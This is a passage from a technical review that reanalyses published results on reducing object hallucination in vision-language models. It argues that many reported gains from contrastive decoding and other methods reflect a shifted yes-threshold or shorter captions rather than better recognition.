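The original VCD paper contains a similar result. On the perception tasks of MME, increasing α from 0.25 to 1.0 raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 1,322 to 1,341, while increasing β from 0 to 0.5 raised it from 1,299 to 1,474. Yin and colleagues measured 1,475 on these tasks with greedy decoding and no contrast. Leng and colleagues took the effect of β as evidence that the constraint it sets plays a critical role in reducing hallucination, but much of the effect may just reflect fewer random answers.

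*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with four contrastive methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. For all four, turning on the constraint lowered CHAIR on AMBER captions and raised F1 on POPE, with no change to how the methods altered the input.

### A moved decision threshold

The answer to a yes-or-no question depends only on the difference between the scores of "yes" and "no". This difference, m, is the log-odds of "yes", and under greedy decoding the model outputs "yes" when m is above zero. Contrastive decoding replaces m with m + α(m − m′), where m′ is the log-odds of "yes" on the altered input.

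The method would reduce hallucination if the added term were strongly negative for hallucinated objects and near zero for real ones. If the term were about the same for every question, it would only move the threshold for saying "yes". The made-up example below adds 0.8 to the log-odds of "yes" for each of eight questions.

| Object | In the image? | Log-odds | Answer | Log-odds + 0.8 | New answer |
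|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | 3.0 | Yes | 3.8 | Yes |
| Cup | Yes | 1.2 | Yes | 2.0 | Yes |
| Chair | Yes | −0.3 | No (wrong) | 0.5 | Yes |
| Handbag | Yes | −0.6 | No (wrong) | 0.2 | Yes |
| Car | No | −0.5 | No | 0.3 | Yes (wrong) |
| Fork | No | −1.4 | No | −0.6 | No |
| Bird | No | −2.5 | No | −1.7 | No |
| Boat | No | −4.0 | No | −3.2 | No |

Accuracy rises from six out of eight to seven, and hallucinations rise from none to one. The model is no better at telling present objects from absent ones, and it still scores the absent car above the handbag, which is present. If the four absent objects were more plausible, with log-odds of −0.2, −0.5, −0.7 and −2.5, the same shift would cause three hallucinations and lower accuracy to five out of eight. VCD's gain on the random split and loss on the adversarial split follow this pattern.

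In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the added term directly. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 COCO questions with greedy decoding and α = 1, and examined its "yes" answers. In the VCD test, 3,453 of these were correct and 257 were hallucinations.

They ranked the answers by how strongly each method pushed them away from "yes" and computed the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination ranks above a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

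| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Average shift, hallucinated "yes" | Average shift, correct "yes" | Hallucinations pushed further towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 (0.49–0.55) | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 (0.60–0.67) | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 (0.66–0.72) | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD pushes hallucinations and correct answers towards "yes" by almost the same amount, although the model contains the information needed to correct only the hallucinations. From the eighth layer onwards, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could tell whether the object was present, with an AUC of about 0.96. But the activations on the noisy image contain much of this information too, and Bendre and colleagues argue that the subtraction largely cancels it.

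An insensitive test could also produce an AUC near 0.5. To rule this out, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift that lowered "yes" when the object was probably absent, and the test produced an AUC of about 0.89 for it. The intervals come from resampling whole images, so they account for questions that share an image or appear in all three splits.

SID's shift carries some information about hallucination, although Bendre and colleagues conclude that it carries none. Its AUC is clearly above chance, and SID pushes correct answers towards "yes" by 1.5 log-odds more than hallucinations. They dismiss this because SID still pushes most hallucinations in the wrong direction, but adding a constant could correct the direction without changing the difference between the two groups. That difference is a weak signal, explaining less than 3% of the variation in the shift.

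The AUC test also leaves out the questions that the model first answered "no", which are the source of VCD's extra correct answers. In a second experiment, which covers all the questions, Bendre and colleagues replaced each method's question-by-question shift with the same number for every question. They first used the method's average effect, then searched for the number that gave the highest accuracy. The false "yes" counts below are again calculated from the accuracies and yes rates.

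| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with the method's average shift | Yes rate | False "yes" (of 4,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no contrast | 85.5 | – | 41.2 | 257 |
| VCD | 85.0 | 86.5 | 48.2 | about 590 |
| ICD | 85.0 | 84.9 | 40.0 | about 220 |
| SID | 85.9 | 86.4 | 44.3 | about 380 |

The best constant, +0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, higher than greedy decoding (85.49%) and all three methods. Using it is equivalent to answering "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" is above about 30%. Yin and colleagues' near-tie rule is almost the same intervention, since it also lowers the probability needed for a "yes", and its average accuracy is almost identical at 86.8%.

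Bendre and colleagues chose the best constant using the test questions, which gives it a small unfair advantage. The average shift is a fairer comparison because choosing it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. By the paired formula, with the 9,000 questions counted as 4,500 independent ones, the average shift's 1.4-point lead over VCD is significant unless the two differ on more than about 24% of answers. Its 0.5-point lead over SID is significant only if they differ on fewer than about 3.4%. There is therefore strong evidence that VCD's question-by-question adjustments do harm, but SID's might be neutral. Neither calculation accounts for correlation between questions about the same image.

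ICD shifts answers in the opposite direction from VCD. It produces fewer hallucinated "yes" answers than greedy decoding, but it also finds fewer real objects, and its accuracy is 0.4 points lower. It would rank best of the three methods if only hallucinations were counted.

Moving the threshold can still help someone who would accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, since LLaVA-1.5-7B misses almost a quarter of the objects that POPE lists as present. But adding a constant does this without the second run of the model that contrastive decoding needs. Some of the apparent benefit may also come from questions that POPE wrongly labels "yes", because any change that makes a model answer "yes" more often raises its score on them.

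### Contrastive decoding on captions

A shift towards "yes" can't directly explain a gain on captions, so both teams also ran CHAIR. Bendre and colleagues used 500 COCO images and three models, two of them newer than LLaVA-1.5. The table gives CHAIR-S at β = 0.1 (lower is better).

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD with sampling | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
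| SID with sampling | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding scores best on every model and stays ahead of both methods when β is 0.2. Some of its leads are small, such as 1.8 points, or nine captions, over SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 500 captions are too few to detect such a difference reliably. In an unpaired comparison, three of the six leads exceed two standard errors: 7.2 points over VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 6.0 and 6.8 points over VCD and SID on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The results don't suggest that contrastive decoding beats greedy decoding, but they don't show that it is worse on all three models. The paper also attributes most of ICD's caption gains to greedy decoding, although its CHAIR comparison doesn't include ICD.

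The table also compares contrastive methods that sample with a baseline that doesn't. Yin and colleagues ran every method greedily on LLaVA-1.5-7B and got a CHAIR-S of 21.6 for the unmodified model, 25.4 for VCD and 24.9 for SID. (These scores are far below Bendre and colleagues', probably because the captions were shorter.) *ASCD* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026), which proposes its own contrastive method, reports similar results from rerunning VCD greedily. VCD raised CHAIR-S from 53.2 to 56.8 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 31.6 to 37.2 on LLaVA-NeXT and from 29.0 to 39.4 on Phi2-SigLIP. ICD was within half a point of the baseline on the first model and worse on the other two.

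Bendre and colleagues then kept the constraint but replaced the contrastive adjustment with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over three runs, CHAIR-S was 51.4 with noise matched to VCD and 57.2 with VCD itself. It was 51.5 with noise matched to SID and 51.8 with SID itself.

The second difference, 0.3 points, is one or two captions out of 500. SID did no better than noise in this test, but a difference this small doesn't show that noise is better. The first difference is larger, but the noise result also beats the constraint alone (53.4) by two points. Random numbers shouldn't improve a caption, so that two-point gap is probably chance and gives an idea of how much these scores vary.

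Bendre and colleagues also checked which words the adjustment favours. Among the object words that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote, VCD raised the scores of 66.5% of the hallucinated ones and 61.1% of the real ones. If those words come from captions written with VCD, this count is biased, because a word with a raised score is more likely to appear.

A second count avoids most of this bias by including the ten top-scoring candidates at each step, whether or not the model chose them. VCD raised the scores of 53.3% of real objects and 49.7% of hallucinated ones, so it barely distinguished between them. SID raised the scores of 58.7% of real objects and lowered those of 61.2% of hallucinated ones, as its designers intended. Of the nine combinations of model and method, only SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B showed this pattern clearly. SID's adjustment therefore seems to contain some information about hallucination on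 that model, even though greedy decoding gives better captions.

### Evidence that some contrastive methods help

The two reanalyses cover three methods and five models between them, and the layer-by-layer analysis covers only LLaVA-1.5-7B, so other contrastive methods could still work. *CONCOR* tests this with multiple-choice questions, on which a bias towards "yes" can't help. Each of its 2,000 main questions shows an image and lists five objects, only one of which is in the image. The model answers each question five times, with the options in different positions, and must be right at least three times.

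| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.1 | 87.2 | 47.2 | 21.8 |
| VCD | 69.2 | 85.1 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| ICD | 77.5 | 87.7 | 41.7 | 12.8 |
| SID | 81.5 | 93.0 | 50.1 | 31.6 |
| AvisC | 83.1 | 91.0 | 71.3 | 39.8 |

AvisC contrasts the real image with a version that keeps only the image tokens receiving unusually high attention. AvisC and SID improve all four models, while VCD makes all four worse. The gains are too large to be sampling error on 2,000 questions, except perhaps SID's 2.9 points on InstructBLIP-7B.

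However, the models sampled their answers, so some of the improvement could come from contrastive decoding making the sampling less random. In CONCOR, Chen and colleagues also measured the raw scores, which don't depend on sampling. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, AvisC increased the present object's score advantage over the absent objects on 98.3% of questions, compared with 74.7% for SID and 41.6% for VCD. Part of this increase could also come from exaggerating preferences the model already had. A comparison with greedy decoding would separate the two explanations.

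On POPE, also with sampling, AvisC raised the share of present objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B found from 74.4% to 76.0%, and lowered false "yes" answers from 8.1% to 7.0% of the questions about absent objects. Moving the threshold for answering "yes" can't improve both. But in Bendre and colleagues' test on the same questions, plain greedy decoding did better on both counts, finding 76.7% of present objects with 5.7% false "yes" answers. On AMBER captions, AvisC slightly raised the share of hallucinated responses, from 46.4% with the sampling baseline to 48.0%, while SID lowered it to 39.0% without reducing coverage.

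Other papers report gains over greedy decoding. *Self-Introspective Decoding* reports that SID raised LLaVA-1.5's adversarial accuracy from 79.1% to 83.2%, but Yin and colleagues found that SID lowered it from 83.6% to 82.3%. The baselines are 4.5 points apart, so the two papers must have used different set-ups.

ASCD changes the model's attention in both runs. In the first, it strengthens selected attention heads that usually focus on text. In the second, it reduces attention to the most important image tokens. It then subtracts the second run's logits from the first's, as usual. *Cross-Modal Attention Calibration for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* describes CMAC, which also uses the model's own attention to create its distorted run.

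Neither method's greedy POPE table gives a yes rate, but a reader can recover it from accuracy and F1. Since 1 − accuracy = (FP + FN)/N and 1 − F1 = (FP + FN)/(2TP + FP + FN), dividing the first by the second gives the yes rate plus the share of present objects. When half the objects are present:

yes rate = (1 − accuracy)/(1 − F1) − ½

The formula is exact for a single split and approximate for ASCD's scores, which are averages.

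| Method | Model (greedy decoding) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Implied yes rate before | Implied yes rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCD | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.37 | 86.53 | 42% | 48% |
| ASCD | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 85.52 | 87.78 | 41% | 47% |
| ASCD | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 83.93 | 84.85 | 39% | 41% |
| ASCD | Qwen2.5-VL | 87.72 | 88.91 | 42% | 45% |
| ASCD | Phi2-SigLIP | 87.19 | 87.81 | 43% | 43% |
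| CMAC | LLaVA-OneVision, popular split | 87.81 | 89.12 | 45% | 44% |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ASCD's gain looks like the result of a shifted decision threshold. The yes rate rises by about six points, the share of questions about absent objects that the model wrongly answers "yes" rises from roughly 6% to 11%, and the accuracy of 86.5% is no higher than a constant shift in the threshold achieves. On Phi2-SigLIP, the yes rate hardly changes, so a threshold shift is a poor explanation for the gain, but the gain is only 0.6 points.

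CMAC is a better counterexample. Its implied yes rate falls slightly on all three splits, so extra "yes" answers can't explain its gains of 0.4 points on the random split, 1.3 on the popular and 0.8 on the adversarial. If each split has 3,000 questions, the 1.3-point gain is statistically significant as long as fewer than about 13% of answers changed between right and wrong, which is plausible but unconfirmed. VCD also gained 0.8 points on the popular split with this newer model, while its implied yes rate fell by about a point. VCD therefore doesn't always push models towards "yes", although Yin and colleagues found that it did so with older models.

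ASCD's gains on captions are much larger than its gains on POPE. Under greedy decoding, it lowered CHAIR-S from 53.2 to 35.6 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and also lowered it on the other four models. Shorter or less detailed captions could explain these drops, but a yes-or-no threshold or a switch from sampling to greedy decoding cannot.

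## Caption metrics: fewer errors or fewer statements

ASCD's drop in CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5-7B is far too large to be sampling error on 500 captions. But a model can lower its CHAIR-S by making fewer mistakes about the objects it names or by naming fewer objects, and readers can't tell which happened from the score alone.

### Why shorter captions score better

Suppose each object mentioned in a caption has a probability q of being hallucinated, independently of the others. A caption with k mentions then contains no hallucination with probability (1 − q)^k, so:

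expected CHAIR-S = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.1, CHAIR-S is 52% for captions with seven mentions and 34% for captions with four. That is an 18-point improvement with no change in how well the model recognises objects. CHAIR-I is 10% in both cases.

Shortening a caption usually also lowers CHAIR-I, because errors are more common towards the end. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO images with greedy decoding and two token limits.

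| Token limit | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 46.2 | 12.9 | 80.3 | 97.2 |
| 64 | 21.0 | 6.2 | 66.3 | 54.9 |

Under greedy decoding, the lower limit only cuts the same captions short, yet CHAIR-S falls by more than half. If mentions increase in proportion to caption length, about 22% of those past the cutoff point are hallucinated, compared with 6% of those before it.

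Cutting the captions short also provides a baseline for judging other methods. It lowered CHAIR-S by 25.2 points and coverage by 14.0, or 1.8 points of CHAIR-S for each point of coverage. With beam search, the ratio was 2.0. If another method's ratio on LLaVA-1.5-7B is no higher than this, a lower token limit would give at least as good a trade-off. This baseline is lenient, because a milder cut would remove only the most error-prone part of the caption and should have a higher ratio.

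A word's position in a caption can by itself serve as a hallucination detector. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked the objects in captions of 5,000 COCO images by how late they appeared, ignoring both the image and the word itself. This ranking had an AUC of 0.83 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its average over six models was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the best of seven published detectors. The effect was weaker in newer models, but still well above chance, with an AUC of 0.74 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

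Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* that a model starts to invent objects when it runs out of ones it can recognise but still has a description to complete, so length itself may not be the underlying cause. When they cropped images to about a third of their area, which left fewer objects to describe, hallucinations appeared earlier in the captions. The same happened when they put two sentences about the image in the prompt and asked for other details. If so, a method could in principle reduce late errors without shortening the caption. But a caption that stops early still gets a better CHAIR score, whatever the reason for the late errors.

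The prompt affects caption length as much as the token limit does. Xing and colleagues warn that asking for a description "in detail" or "in brief" biases CHAIR. When Yan and colleagues reworded an AMBER prompt, one model's captions fell from 105 words to 10. A fair comparison therefore needs the same prompt and token limit for both methods. Even then, one method's captions may end long before the limit.

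### What string matching misses and miscounts

CHAIR's scorer looks for words from a list and ignores their context. Chen, Yang and colleagues describe several resulting errors:

- Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B often used "orange" as a colour, and the scorer counted it as a hallucinated fruit.
- If a caption of an empty park calls it a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, the scorer counts "people" as a hallucination.
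- If a caption quotes the words on a shirt and they include "cat", the scorer counts a cat.
- If a caption describes two people and the image shows one, the scorer finds no error.

They left "orange" out of their main analysis and found that including it did not change their conclusions about detectors.

Most of these errors affect two methods equally when their captions have the same style, but they matter more when a method changes the style. Captions from LLaVA-type models often end with a remark about the mood of a scene or what people might do there. Removing these remarks can lower CHAIR even if the model makes the same claims about what is in the image.

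Coverage uses the same word list, so it also ignores anything not on that list. A caption can lose every colour, action and spatial relation without losing coverage. Steady coverage therefore shows that the model still names the listed objects, but not that its captions are as informative as before.

### Six decoding-time methods scored with coverage

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested whether mitigation methods lower hallucination scores by making models say less. They applied six methods, none of which requires retraining the model, to 7B versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. VCD and M3ID are contrastive methods, AGLA and CAAC adjust how the model uses attention to the image, and CEI and AFTER change internal activations. The table gives CHAIR-S and then coverage for 500 COCO images, with a limit of 512 tokens.

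| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 46.6 / 79.6 | 33.0 / 64.7 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| VCD | 53.8 / 80.0 | 42.6 / 69.9 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 56.2 / 82.2 | 40.8 / 65.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |
| AGLA | 55.2 / 78.2 | 29.6 / 59.4 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
| CAAC | 38.2 / 74.4 | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.6 / 64.5 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AFTER | 39.6 / 76.5 | 25.8 / 62.9 | 30.6 / 69.4 |

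CHAIR-S fell in ten of the 18 combinations of method and model. In eight of those ten, coverage also fell, by between 1.8 and 11.0 points. In the other two, CAAC and CEI on LLaVA-NeXT, coverage stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline, but CHAIR-S fell by only 3.0 and 2.4 points. Those reductions amount to 15 and 12 captions, and a sample of 500 is too small to establish differences of that size. On LLaVA-1.5, CAAC and CEI had the lowest coverage of all the methods. Fazli was also the lead author of the papers that introduced CAAC and CEI.

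On LLaVA-1.5, CEI lowered CHAIR-S by 1.4 points for each point of coverage it lost, CAAC by 1.6 and AFTER by 2.3. Cutting captions short lowered it by 1.8 on the same model, so CEI and CAAC did no better than shortening captions, and AFTER did only slightly better. The ratios on InstructBLIP look more favourable, at 3.1 to 4.2, but the 1.8 figure comes from LLaVA-1.5 and may not apply to InstructBLIP.

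Average caption length is a poor substitute for coverage. On LLaVA-NeXT, AFTER lengthened captions from 173 to 216 tokens, but coverage fell. On InstructBLIP, CEI barely changed caption length, but coverage fell by 6.5 points.

#### How strong the correlations are

Fazli and colleagues summarise the trade-off on LLaVA-NeXT with correlations of 0.73 between CHAIR-S and coverage on COCO and 0.70 between Hal and Cover on AMBER. Each correlation rests on only seven points, the unmodified model and the six methods, so the 95% intervals are wide (about −0.05 to 0.96 and −0.11 to 0.95) and neither correlation differs significantly from zero. Each also falls to 0.47 when one method is removed, VCD for COCO and AFTER for AMBER.

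Their full results allow the same calculation for the other two models.

| Model | COCO: CHAIR-S and coverage | AMBER: Hal and Cover |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.79 | 0.20 |

All six correlations are positive, and three exceed the threshold for significance with seven data points, which is about 0.75. They support the general claim better than the two published figures do, but they are not independent because the models share test images and methods. The correlation for InstructBLIP on AMBER is an exception to the pattern, at 0.20.

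A correlation also doesn't show how much coverage a method gives up. On AMBER, CAAC lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with a hallucination (Hal) from 31.3% to 23.0%, while coverage (Cover) fell from 48.7 to 48.3. That is 83 fewer hallucinated responses out of 1,004 with almost no loss of coverage, a good result that the correlation of 0.77 obscures. AFTER lowered LLaVA-NeXT's Hal by 14.7 points and its Cover by 2.4 points, but this result is less convincing because AFTER includes a small network trained on AMBER data.

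Differences in decoding and settings also affect the comparison. The baseline used greedy decoding, but AGLA's code samples by default, which may explain part of its poor CHAIR-S score on LLaVA-1.5. CEI used settings chosen separately for each model, whereas VCD, M3ID and AFTER used the same settings on all three models.

#### Changes on MMStar

To test whether mitigation harms other abilities, Fazli and colleagues used MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions selected because models can't answer them from the text alone. Changes in overall accuracy ranged from −3.7 to +1.8 points, and each method improved at most one of the three models by more than a few tenths of a point. AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points and lowered its science score by 10.4. AFTER raised InstructBLIP's coarse perception score by 7.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 4.4.

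Each of the six categories has only 250 questions, so one answer changes the score by 0.4 points. The 95% interval for a difference extends 5.5 points either way if 20% of answers change between right and wrong, and 7.8 points if 40% do. A 40% rate is plausible, because the models score only a little above the 25% expected from guessing on four options, and guesses change easily. With 108 comparisons (six methods, three models and six categories), about five would look significant by chance. The 10.4-point fall may be real, but most of the other category results could be noise.

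Fazli and colleagues conclude that the methods systematically damage fine-grained perception. Scores in this category fell in 14 of 18 cases, and the average change across all 18 was a drop of 1.5 points, or about four of the 250 questions. But all six methods are compared with the same baseline score for each model. If the unmodified model happened to guess well on those questions, all six would appear to do harm.

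The overall scores are more informative because they cover 1,500 questions. On InstructBLIP, VCD lost 3.5 points and CEI 3.7, and both losses would be significant even if 40% of answers changed. Most of the other overall changes are too small to interpret.

### An attention-head method compared at fixed token limits

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, report more controls than most mitigation papers. Their method for LLaVA-1.5-7B has three steps:

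1. Rank the model's 1,024 attention heads by how much their attention to the image drops around hallucinated words. Then switch off candidate heads one at a time and keep the 32 with the largest effect on the probability of those words.
2. Train a small adapter (a set of added weights) that changes only these heads. The training pairs a human-written COCO caption, as the better answer, with one of the model's own hallucinated captions, as the worse one.
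3. While the model writes, lower the scores of object words whenever the 32 heads pay little attention to the image.

On 400 held-out images, CHAIR-S fell from 37.0 to 23.0 (95% interval for the paired difference, −19 to −9 points), and CHAIR-I fell from 15.6 to 9.6. Neither drop is sampling error, but captions also shrank from 61.1 words to 29.6, and coverage fell from 78% to 70%. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that the training data encourage shorter captions, because human COCO captions are much shorter than the model's own.

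The method reduced CHAIR-S by 14 points and coverage by 8, a ratio of about 1.8. Xing and colleagues got the same ratio from the same model by lowering the token limit. The two papers used different samples of COCO images, so the match is only approximate.

Sandhu and colleagues then compared the methods at three token limits. They calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping over images, but reported none for their own method at these limits.

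| Token limit | Baseline CHAIR-S (95% interval) | Baseline words | Their method's CHAIR-S | Their method's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0 (23.8–32.3) | 49.5 | 21.5 | 27.9 |
| 80 | 36.5 (31.8–41.3) | 60.8 | 23.0 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 51.3 (46.5–56.0) | 84.2 | 21.5 | 43.7 |

Doubling the limit from 64 to 128 tokens raised the baseline's CHAIR-S by 23 points. But when compared at the same limit, VCD and SPIN, which suppresses attention heads during decoding, always stayed within four points of the baseline.

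Sandhu and colleagues conclude that their gain is not purely an effect of length, because it persists at every token limit and grows from 23% at 64 tokens to 58% at 128. But captions written under the same limit still differed in length, and the difference grew along with the gain. The baseline's captions were 22 words longer than their method's at 64 tokens and 40 words longer at 128.

The captions are closest in length when their method is run at 128 tokens (43.7 words, CHAIR-S 21.5) and the baseline at 64 tokens (49.5 words, CHAIR-S 28.0). Between 64 and 80 tokens, the baseline's CHAIR-S rose by about 0.75 points per extra word. At that rate, the six-word difference accounts for roughly 4.4 of the 6.5 points between them, leaving about two points, or eight captions out of 400.

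Some of the figures at fixed limits are also inconsistent with greedy decoding, under which a higher limit can only add text to the end of a caption and so can't remove a hallucination. When the limit rises from 80 to 128 tokens, CHAIR-S falls from 23.0 to 21.5 for their method and from 26.5 to 22.3 for the adapter alone. If the trained models decoded greedily, something besides the limit must have changed between runs. The trained models' scores at 80 tokens are identical to those in the main comparison, so the 80-token row is probably not a separate test.

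Another control replaced the 32 chosen heads with random ones from the same layers. On 200 other images, the adapter for random heads had a CHAIR-S of 40.0, about the same as the baseline, while the adapter for the chosen heads had 10.0. The choice of heads clearly matters, but I am less sure what those heads control. If only the adapter for the chosen heads shortened the captions, length could explain much of this difference too. That adapter had a CHAIR-S of 26.5 on the 400 images, more than five standard errors above 10.0, so the two tests must have differed in more than their images.

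The third step hardly changes caption length. Used alone in the main comparison, it lowered CHAIR-S by 6.0 points, with an interval of −11.3 to −0.8. At limits of 64 and 128 tokens, the drops were only 1.3 and 2.0 points. The words it penalises also come from COCO's object classes, which are the words CHAIR counts. The penalty could therefore steer the model from a listed object to an unlisted one, such as a lamp, and CHAIR scores would improve even if the lamp were invented too.

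### Preference training

Sandhu and colleagues' adapter uses preference training, which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Preference training often produces much larger gains on captions than decoding methods do. The table compares three papers that trained LLaVA-1.5-7B this way. Their test set-ups differ, so only scores within a row can be safely compared. A dash marks a score that is missing from a paper's main results.

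| Source | CHAIR-S | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Seeing*, standard training | 53.0 → 37.7 | 35.9 → 25.2 | 51.7 → 49.9 | 84.2 → 83.9 |
| Lu and colleagues, smaller training set | 51.0 → 38.1 | – | – | 85.9 → 85.6 |
| Lu and colleagues, larger training set | 51.0 → 23.2 | – | – | 85.9 → 85.0 |
| Nam and Jeong | 51.3 → 4.0 | 36.8 → 9.6 | – | – |

*Beyond Seeing* measured CHAIR-S on Object HalBench, a captioning test. All its scores on this test are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which is consistent with a set of 300 responses. The 15.3-point drop would then be a difference of 46 responses, or nearly four standard errors even in an unpaired comparison. The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated training runs, so the variation between training seeds is unknown, but it would have to be very large to produce a drop of this size. Three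 other versions of the training gave similar CHAIR-S scores, between 36.0 and 40.3.

Coverage fell by 1.8 points on AMBER, so some of the improvement may come from the model mentioning fewer objects. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 7.7% to 5.2%. For every 100 objects the original model mentioned, about 92.3 were real and 7.7 were hallucinated. If the number of real objects fell by 3.5% after training, the same relative drop as coverage, about 89.1 remained. The number of hallucinated objects then fell by roughly 2.8, to about 4.9.

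If the trained model had only left out the most error-prone part of each caption, where about 22% of mentions are wrong, it would have dropped about 0.9 hallucinated objects along with those 3.2 real ones. By this estimate, shorter descriptions explain about a third of the improvement. The 22% comes from COCO captions, and AMBER averages its error rate over responses, so the one-third figure is uncertain. But the loss of coverage seems too small to explain most of the gain.

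The training made the model better at leaving doubtful objects out of its descriptions, but did not improve its answers to direct questions about whether an object was there. Its F1 on POPE, which asks such questions, fell by 0.3 points.

Lu and colleagues train on pairs of answers with the same number of sentences, so the training doesn't directly reward shorter captions. The better answer is the model's own description, and the worse answer is the same description with some sentences replaced by invented ones. Each invented sentence opens with a stock phrase such as "There is a" or "You can see a", so the model could learn to avoid sentences of that kind, even true ones, and list fewer objects. The main results include neither coverage nor caption length, so they can't rule this out.

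The method also lowers CHAIR-S on a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B, from 44.4 to 23.8. Lu and colleagues attribute the slightly lower POPE scores to training only on descriptions. When they asked the models to describe the image before answering, F1 was 86.9 for the original model and 87.4 for the version with more training data, a difference too small to show whether this explanation is right.

*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) reports the largest gains. Its method generates new pictures from the model's captions of an image, then uses a larger model to list the objects that those pictures share with the original. The model writes several descriptions using this list, and the larger model picks the most and least accurate as a training pair. After training on these pairs, the share of Object HalBench responses containing a hallucinated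 object fell from 51.3% to 4.0%.

The paper's main table reports AMBER's three error scores but not Cover, so it doesn't show how much the trained model still describes. If the error rate per object had stayed the same, captions would have had to name almost 80% fewer objects for Hal to fall from 36.8 to 9.6. The error rate fell from 7.9% to 1.8%, but a model that named only the most obvious objects would also have a low error rate. Accuracy rose from 33.4% to 35.4% on MMStar and from 61.9% to 64.4% on CV-Bench, another test of visual understanding. These results suggest that the training did no general damage, but they can't show whether descriptions became sparser, because neither test requires a description.

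A method can also improve caption scores while making the model much worse on other benchmarks. RLAIF-V, an earlier method that trains on feedback from open models, has the lowest CHAIR-S in Lu and colleagues' comparison table, 20.8, but its POPE F1 is 78.9, seven points below the original model's. In Nam and Jeong's table, it lowers the share of hallucinated responses on Object HalBench to 8.6%, but accuracy on CV-Bench falls from 61.9% to 42.4%.

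### Lower CHAIR at steady coverage

A few methods reportedly reduce hallucinations with almost no change in coverage or length. One is HalTrapper, which Zheng and colleagues based on their idea that models invent objects to complete a description. It lets the model finish a caption, then adds "There is also" so that the model names one more object, which is often invented. If an object in the caption drew attention to similar parts of the image as this extra object, HalTrapper treats it as a suspected hallucination. It also asks the model to imagine what might lie outside the frame and adds objects that come up repeatedly to the list of suspected hallucinations. It then uses contrastive decoding to write the caption again, with the listed names added to the altered input so that the subtraction lowers their scores.

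| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 512 tokens | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 52.2 | 14.6 | 80.3 | 100.8 |
| Greedy with HalTrapper | 41.6 | 11.9 | 80.1 | 100.0 |
| Beam search | 55.6 | 15.8 | 81.0 | 104.2 |
| Beam search with HalTrapper | 45.2 | 12.1 | 81.2 | 101.8 |

With greedy decoding, the gain of 10.6 points is 53 captions out of 500, which is more than three standard errors even without pairing the captions. Coverage fell by only 0.2 points, so the ratio between the two changes is far better than the 1.8 from cutting captions short. Mentions of hallucinated objects fell from about 17 per 100 mentions of real ones to 13.5. Shorter captions can't explain this. A switch from sampling to greedy decoding can't either, because both captions in each comparison used the same decoding rule.

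Xing and colleagues also kept coverage steady, by retraining the model with a different ordering of the image tokens. With a limit of 512 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 46.2 to 43.0, while coverage went from 80.3 to 80.4 and length from 97.2 to 96.6. At 64 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 21.0 to 18.2, again with steady coverage. Length therefore can't explain the gains, but they amount to only 16 and 14 captions. The larger gain would be significant only if fewer than about 13% of captions changed status, which is unlikely for a retrained model that writes different captions throughout.

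HalTrapper's results on AMBER include two newer models.

| Model | Hal before | Hal after | Cover before | Cover after |
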